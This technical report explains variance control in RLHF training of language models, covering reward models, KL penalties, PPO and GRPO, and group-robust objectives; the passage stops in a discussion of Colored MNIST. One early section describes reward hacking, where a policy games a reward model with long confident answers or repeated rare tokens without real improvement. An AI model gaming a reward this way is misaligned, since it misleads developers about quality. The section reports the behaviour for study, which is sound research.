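# Variance control in RLHF: group-robust objectives and adaptive KL regularisation

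## Training against a reward model, and three kinds of variance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, where a person can say which of two answers is better but cannot easily write down the rule. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

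The usual aim is a high average score over all prompts. That average can rise while some kinds of prompt improve quickly and others stall, and part of the rise may come from scoring errors. Researchers have tried to control these problems by modifying the same basic procedure. They give more weight to data on which the model does poorly, vary the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or set a hard limit on how far the model can move.

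*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the procedure into three steps. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which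 is over a hundred times larger.

In the third step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The frozen model from the first step is the reference policy.

### The reward model and its errors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2:

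$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the human comparisons, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

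The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for that prompt would fit the human data equally well, so the loss doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. This makes it difficult to say whether performance is worse on one kind of prompt than another.

The fit is also imperfect. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers who had contributed training data, and 69.6% of those made by labelers who had not. The labelers themselves agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons, so much of the error reflects disagreement among people.

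Reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors. Reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well but help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. This differs from overfitting because the policy may also earn higher scores on new prompts, even though the scores no longer reflect what people want. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

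### The KL penalty

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference. The third step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

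Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and training has moved the policy to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. (The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions would give 0.51.) If the first response scores 1 and the second 0, training has raised the mean reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.037, and further training would push the first response to nearly 100%. At β = 1 the penalty of 0.37 cancels most of the gain, and the objective is highest when the first response has a probability of about 73%, a value that follows from a general formula for the optimal policy.

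*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this penalty to GPT-2 and gave two main reasons for it. One is to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained on text from the original model, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. For a single response, the penalty is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. If the reference produces a response once in a thousand tries and the policy produces it every second time, the penalty is 6.2β. Because the penalty grows only with the log of the ratio, it offers less protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, with a few responses scored far too high.

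The other reason for the penalty is diversity. With no penalty, the best policy gives every prompt its single top-scoring response. The penalty contains a term that rewards entropy, meaning spread in the policy's distribution, which works against that collapse, but only weakly. The usual direction of KL penalises a policy heavily for giving responses the reference would hardly ever give, and lightly for dropping ones the reference often gives. In the example above, a policy that abandoned the second response would have a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69, whereas the divergence in the other direction would be infinite.

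According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include this penalty, usually with a fixed β, though some systems change β during a run. Training on verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct, often omits the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which train models on mathematics problems, both dropped it to encourage exploration.

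### One update with PPO, and with GRPO

InstructGPT was optimised with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. In each update, the policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the response's return is that score minus the KL penalties summed over its tokens.

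Next, the algorithm estimates which tokens did better than expected. A separate network, the critic, predicts the remaining return at every token. The advantage $A$ of a token is roughly the return that followed minus the critic's prediction. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Generating text is expensive, so a trainer usually takes several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the change with the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of writing, and maximises

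$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, the expression is flat for a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by more than 20%, so the token gets no further push. A token with a negative advantage gets no further downward push once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If a step has moved a token's probability the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the gradient can still correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured a normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any restraint, which was worse than a random policy.

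Clipping discourages large changes from the policy of a few steps earlier, whereas the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference policy. A long run of small clipped steps can still end very far from the reference policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and discards the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic must predict a value at each one. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with one another:

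$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage, and GRPO moves the KL term out of the reward and into the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an older version of the policy wrote the responses, this KL term lacks a correcting weight, so its gradient generally differs from that of the intended penalty.

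Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. If one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples every advantage, but if four in eight are correct, it only doubles them. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division for this reason. Lambert notes that without it, hard prompts count for less, though a single success on one may carry the most useful signal. When all the rewards are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero, and *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

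In GRPO, a "group" is a set of responses to one prompt. In the literature on fairness and robustness, it is a subset of the data, such as medical questions, hard problems, or the preferences of one population. These meanings are unrelated, so this report uses "rollout set" for the first and "data group" for the second.

### Three quantities called variance

Between-group variance is the variance of mean return across data groups. Within-prompt reward variance is the spread of rewards across a policy's responses to one prompt. Gradient variance is the sampling noise in the estimated update direction, which arises because each update uses a limited number of sampled responses.

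The invented example below has two prompts, each representing a separate data group, and no KL penalty. For each prompt, the policy has two equally likely responses and one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of the first response. The gradient is estimated from a single sampled response. For the last column, a baseline, here the prompt's mean reward, is subtracted from the response's reward before the gradient is estimated.

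| Prompt | Rewards of the two responses | Mean reward | Within-prompt reward variance | Gradient variance, no baseline | Gradient variance, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (arithmetic) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| B (legal advice) | 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

The between-group variance is that of the two means, 0.9 and 0.2, which comes to 0.1225.

Prompt A offers nothing to learn, since both responses are equally good. Without a baseline, each update still pushes towards whichever response was sampled. These pushes average out to zero over many samples, but individually they are noise, and they give prompt A a much larger gradient variance than prompt B. Subtracting the mean reward removes this noise. It also removes the noise on prompt B, where every sample then gives the correct gradient of 0.1. (The noise cancels completely only because there are two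 equally likely responses; in a real model, a baseline reduces it.) The baseline changes neither the within-prompt reward variance nor the between-group variance.

Reducing gradient variance is helpful because it makes updates more reliable for the same number of samples. PPO's critic and GRPO's subtraction of the mean both do this, but neither addresses the gap between A and B. If both of B's responses are in the rollout set, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and it would give them the same advantages if they had scored 1.0 and 0.6.

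Lowering the between-group variance is a goal in its own right, but the objective must also reward a high mean, because making the arithmetic answers worse would lower the variance too. The scores must also be comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. Adding 0.7 to both of B's scores would fit the human comparisons just as well and bring the between-group variance to zero without changing a single response. Such offsets are unlikely to be arbitrary in practice, because a single network scores all prompts, but the loss does not constrain them. Verifiable rewards are easier to compare, since a 1 means a correct answer on every prompt, although a low mean may then show only that the problems are hard.

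Of the three kinds of variance, training needs only within-prompt reward variance. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time a policy takes to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the within-prompt reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The reward model's accuracy does not help, because accuracy depends only on how the responses are ranked. Scores of 0.501 and 0.500 can rank two answers correctly and still give the policy almost no gradient to follow. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so low reward variance slows learning even when gradient variance is zero.

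Experiments by Razin and colleagues, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this for training on sampled gradients. In some of them, training on a proxy reward model with a larger variance improved the policy more than training on the true reward did. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1. This does not fully solve the problem of low variance, because it magnifies the reward model's errors along with its real distinctions, and a difference of 0.01 may be only error. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model that separates one policy's responses well can give another policy's responses nearly equal rewards, so a trainer has to measure the variance on the policy being trained.

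## How one KL coefficient treats different prompts

Most RLHF systems use the same coefficient β to penalise divergence from the reference policy on every prompt. This penalty restrains the policy far more on some prompts than on others because within-prompt reward variance differs from prompt to prompt.

### The best policy for a single prompt

Take one prompt and suppose the policy could be any distribution over responses. The distribution that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is

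$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each response starts from its reference probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is a rearrangement of the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

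$Z$ does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser. If β = 1 and two responses that score 1 and 0 are equally likely under the reference policy, π* gives the first a probability of e/(e + 1), the 73% quoted earlier.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the formula as a weighted geometric average of the reference, with weight 1, and a distribution proportional to $e^{r}$, with weight 1/β. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the reward depends only on correctness, the optimum therefore preserves the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) points this out for a model trained against a teacher derived from itself.

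### Reward gained and divergence spent

Let $V$ be the variance of the reward under the reference policy. When the spread of rewards is small compared with β, the optimal policy has approximately

$$\text{reward gain}\approx\frac{V}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{V}{2\beta^2}.$$

To derive this, write $t=1/\beta$ and expand the logarithm of $Z$ as a function of $t$:

$$K(t)=\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{tr}\big]=mt+\tfrac12Vt^2+\dots,$$

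where $m$ is the mean reward under the reference. The mean reward under π* is the derivative $K'(t)=m+Vt+\dots$, and the divergence is $tK'(t)-K(t)=\tfrac12Vt^2+\dots$. The omitted terms depend on skewness and higher moments. They vanish for Gaussian rewards, which makes both results exact at any β.

In the two-response example with β = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.25 and a divergence of 0.125, while the true values are 0.231 and 0.111. At β = 0.1 it predicts a gain of 2.5, although the largest possible gain is 0.5.

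The table applies the formulas to two invented prompts with Gaussian rewards. Divergence is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Prompt | Reward standard deviation | β | Reward gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

The standard deviation of reward on prompt B is a fifth of that on prompt A, so at the same β the policy achieves only a twenty-fifth of the reward gain and KL divergence on B. Lowering β to 0.4 on B lets the policy move as far there as it does on A at the original β. The reward gain on B is still only 0.1, because its responses differ less in reward.

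A uniform β therefore affects prompts differently, but that alone does not make it a mistake. At the optimum, a little extra divergence raises the reward by β per nat on every prompt, so a uniform β gives the most total reward for a given total divergence. At β = 2, the two prompts together gain 0.52 in reward for 0.13 nats of divergence. Splitting the same 0.13 nats equally between them would gain only 0.43.

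Lowering β on B makes sense if a point of reward matters more there, or if the reward model understates how much B's responses differ. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means that judges prefer the higher-scoring response 55% of the time. A small spread may mean that people hardly care which response they get, so it isn't enough reason to lower β on a prompt.

### Low reward and low reward variance

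The mean reward $m$ does not appear in either formula, so a prompt whose responses average −3 gains as much as one whose responses average +3 if their rewards have the same spread. A prompt with a low mean and a high variance is promising because the policy already produces some better responses, and training can make them more frequent. If the mean and variance are both low, nearly all the responses are about equally bad.

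When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, a prompt with success rate $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. Success rates of 1% and 99% therefore give the same variance, 0.0099, although one prompt is nearly hopeless and the other nearly solved. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed both cases when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Easy questions soon stopped producing gradients, while hard ones improved slowly and many errors remained. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight independent responses have only a 7.7% chance of including a correct one. The true figure is probably lower, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail in similar ways.

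The KL penalty is not always the reason a hard prompt's success rate stays low. For binary rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, enough to lift a success rate of 1% above 99%. But training may take far too long to reach that optimal policy.

### How low variance slows training

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt is at most proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses to that prompt. This bound does not depend on the mean reward. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had poor rewards with almost no variance, and reinforcement learning barely improved those rewards.

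The experiments used Adam, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contributed little compared with the rest. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus were inadequate. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

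A small initial gradient does not prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. In their 2025 paper on reward models, Razin and colleagues showed that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which limits this growth. They used this result to derive the minimum training time given earlier, which depends on the average variance over the training prompts. For simplified policies with a separate parameter for every response, their bound applies to each prompt and grows as 1/σ, so prompt B's minimum time would be five times prompt A's.

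The theorem holds with or without a KL penalty, so lowering β cannot remove the delay. At the first step, β has no influence because the policy still equals the reference, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a given improvement in true reward can take arbitrarily long with some perfectly accurate reward model but happen quickly with another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above everything else. Accuracy still affects which responses training favours, and Razin and colleagues note that less accurate reward models are usually more prone to reward hacking.

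To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on preference data, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt, but on those prompts it changes the optimal policy just as multiplying β by 1,000 would. The table leaves out two of the five trained models.

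| Reward used for training | Within-prompt reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
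| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team rescaled each reward to an overall variance of about 1, so each variance in the table is also roughly a share of the total. Only about a quarter of the variance in the true reward lies within prompts. The rest lies between prompts, and the policy can't use it to learn which response to prefer.

The policies were trained with RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation, using a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. True quality improved much more slowly under the shrunken true reward than under the less accurate reward models. One trained reward model outperformed the true reward in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, gains from the trained models levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall.

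Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. Six models is a small sample, and the correlation for variance fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy and to 0.26 when that policy had first been fine-tuned on the data used for the reward models. In the last case, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little. Variance correlated more strongly with the reward used in training, at 0.98, 0.94 and 0.66 in the same three settings.

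Multiplying all rewards by a constant also raises their variance, but it did not change these trends in preliminary experiments. This scaling magnifies sampling noise along with the signal.

### One reward model, several policies

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes that response will learn quickly. A policy that almost never writes it will receive nearly constant rewards, even if it writes other excellent responses and has the same true average quality. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can train one set of starting policies quickly and another set arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse.

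Tests of this used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and policies with 1 to 3 billion. The table shows the rise in true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
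| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smaller policies has a different best reward model, though the lead on Pythia-1B is within the variation between runs. GRM-Llama is best on every larger policy. The theorem shows that the ranking can change with the policy, but these results give only modest evidence that it often does.

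RM-Gemma shows that reward variance is a limited guide to gains in true reward. On all six policies, it had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, and on four of the six it produced the smallest rise in true reward.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation σ of the rollout set but does not rescale the KL penalty. Maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]/\sigma-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the effective KL coefficient is βσ. For prompt B, with β = 2 and σ = 0.2, the coefficient falls to 0.4, the same reduction made by hand in the earlier table. In the Gaussian case, GRPO lets the policy move the same distance, $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats, on every prompt, and the gain is σ/β instead of V/β. Dr. GRPO, Liu and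 colleagues' variant, omits the division and so keeps the original β. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses Dr. GRPO with five responses per prompt.

This equivalence is only approximate in practice. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's KL estimate has a different gradient from the usual penalty, which changes the form of the optimal policy. σ also shifts as the policy changes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this process for binary rewards with the usual penalty, assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum. By his formula, at β = 2 a prompt with an initial success rate of 50% settles at about 76%, and one that starts at 1% settles at about 7%. Without dividing by σ, they would reach 62% and 1.6%.

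*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as a change of objective. For binary rewards, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, so a small improvement at $p$ = 1% counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

Both analyses assume very large rollout sets, and small ones weaken the boost for hard prompts. At $p$ = 1%, the true standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by it should multiply the reward signal by ten. But if one response in a set of eight succeeds, dividing by the set's own standard deviation only triples the signal.

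Dividing by the standard deviation can also speed up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treat the division as setting a separate step size for each prompt. The reward surface is flatter where variance is low, so a larger step is safe there. Their analysis omits the KL penalty and assumes that different prompts' gradients do not interfere. Under those conditions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same method without the division when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In their experiments on mathematics problems, division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, when variances differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters it made no statistically detectable difference.

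### When all the rewards are equal

Rollout sets with equal rewards have zero advantages, so the reward contributes no gradient. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the same principle to graded scores from a written rubric and adapts prompts so that the policy's responses receive different scores. With eight independent responses, a success rate of either 1% or 99% produces a set of equal rewards about 92% of the time. (Such prompts also alter how much each task counts in a mixed batch.)

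GRPO's separate KL term remains active on these sets. Once the policy has moved away from the reference, the only direct effect of such a prompt is to pull the policy back, whether every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

When responses have equal rewards, subtracting the KL penalty from each reward before standardising usually turns small differences in penalty into full-sized advantages. Standardising divides these differences by their own standard deviation, so β cancels and its size no longer matters. Yao and colleagues avoid this by computing advantages from the original rewards and adding the KL term afterwards.

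## Objectives that weigh groups of data

The KL coefficient limits how far training moves a policy on each prompt. A developer can also change how much each kind of prompt counts towards the objective. Most methods for doing this come from supervised learning, where a model can be accurate on average and still fail on a rare kind of example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It classified 97.3% of new images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group, waterbirds against a land background. Most waterbirds in the training images had water behind them, and the network had learned to rely on the background.

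Suppose the data fall into $m$ data groups of equal size. Let $J_g$ be the policy's mean return on group $g$, and let $L_g=-J_g$ be its mean loss. The ordinary objective is the average,

$$\bar J=\frac1m\sum_{g=1}^m J_g.$$

Each update then sums the groups' gradients, each weighted by $1/m$. The ordinary average instead weights each group by its share of the data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so that group had about 1% of the weight in the ordinary average.

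### The worst-group objective

Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group currently does worst. The usual name for this is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In symbols,

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1,$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the maximum over $q$ puts all the weight on the worst group. The right-hand side describes a game. The learner changes θ to lower the weighted loss, while an adversary, which is only a rule for updating $m$ numbers, changes $q$ to raise it.

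At each step, the algorithm draws an example from some group and multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to the running time. They prove that, for convex losses, its error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

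The weight updates compound. If three groups had constant losses of 1, 2 and 3, and each received one update per round with η = 0.1, their weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 after ten rounds. After fifty rounds, the worst group would have over 99% of the weight. In real training, its loss usually falls before then, and weight shifts to other groups.

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. When the losses are convex, some fixed set of group weights gives the solution that minimises the worst-group loss, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues compared equal sampling with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA (predicting hair colour in celebrity photographs) and MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another). Equal sampling came close on the image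 datasets, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3% against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### A softened worst case

The maximum depends on a single group, and its gradient jumps whenever another group becomes the worst. A smooth substitute is the log-sum-exp,

$$S_\tau=\frac1\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_g e^{\tau L_g}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial S_\tau}{\partial L_g}=\frac{e^{\tau L_g}}{\sum_h e^{\tau L_h}}.$$

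The derivative is the group's gradient weight, a softmax of the losses. Losses of 1, 2 and 3 with a sharpness of τ = 1 give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At τ = 0.1 the weights are nearly equal, at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. At τ = 10 the worst group has more than 99.99% of the weight.

This formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with groups in place of responses, losses in place of rewards, and 1/τ in place of β. $S_\tau$ is the maximum of $\sum_g q_gL_g-\frac1\tau\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{uniform})$ over all choices of weights $q$. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use exponential weights to train language models on mathematics problems and show that this amounts to optimising such a softened objective.

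For small τ, the same expansion as before gives

$$S_\tau\approx\bar L+\frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m),$$

so a mildly softened worst case is nearly the average loss plus a penalty on between-group variance.

### Penalising between-group variance

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed using such a penalty directly. In terms of returns, the objective is

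$$J_\lambda=\bar J-\lambda V,\qquad V=\frac1m\sum_g (J_g-\bar J)^2.$$

(They add the variance to the sum of the losses instead of the mean, so their coefficient is $m$ times the λ used here.) Differentiating with respect to $J_g$ gives the weight on that group's gradient:

$$w_g=\frac1m\big[1-2\lambda(J_g-\bar J)\big].$$

The weights always sum to 1. A group's weight turns negative once its return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ).

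If the mean returns of two groups differ by $D$, each lies $D/2$ from their average, and the variance is $D^2/4$. The better group's weight is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\lambda D}{2}$ and the worse group's is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\lambda D}{2}$. The table compares these weights at $D = 2$ with those of the softened worst case. It uses $\tau = 2\lambda$, the sharpness at which the two objectives agree for small gaps.

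| λ | Variance penalty: better group, worse group | Softened worst case: better group, worse group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.02, 0.98 |

At λ = 0.01 the penalty barely changes training. At λ = 0.5 it gives the same update as the worst-group objective. At λ = 1 it pushes the policy to do worse on the better group. The softmax and worst-group weights can't do this because they are never negative.

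The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards and the definition of variance. Doubling every reward doubles $D$, so keeping the same weights requires halving λ. Sample variance divides by $m-1$ instead of $m$, which doubles the penalty for two groups and makes the weights $\tfrac12\mp\lambda D$. With $D$ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. By default, NumPy's variance function divides by $m$ and PyTorch's divides by $m-1$.

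A negative weight does not always lower the better group's return, because both groups share the model's parameters. Suppose the two groups' gradients have equal length, and the better group has weight −0.5 and the other 1.5. A small step then raises the better group's return if the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds 1/3, and lowers it if the gradients are perpendicular.

The variance penalty can reward what philosophers call levelling down, which is making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. If two groups have returns of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the objective at λ = 1 is 1. If the better group's return drops to 2, the mean falls to 1.5 and the variance to 0.25, and the objective rises to 1.25. The worst-group objective is 1 in both cases, and the average is higher before the drop. If the worse group can't improve, lowering the better group's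 return raises the objective until the gap is 1/λ. At λ = 0.01, this affects only gaps larger than 100.

Krueger and colleagues sought equal performance across the training groups because they expected it to carry over to new kinds of data. They accepted that their method may raise the loss on the best-performing groups. Some writers on fairness, by contrast, treat equal performance as a goal in itself.

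### Why equal performance might remove shortcuts

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by their backgrounds, since most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. Such a classifier fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference is evidence that the background is unreliable, and mixing the photographs together loses that evidence. An animal's shape should be invariant, identifying it equally well in both countries.

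Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green handwritten digits that later papers also used. The task is to predict whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training group, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test data.

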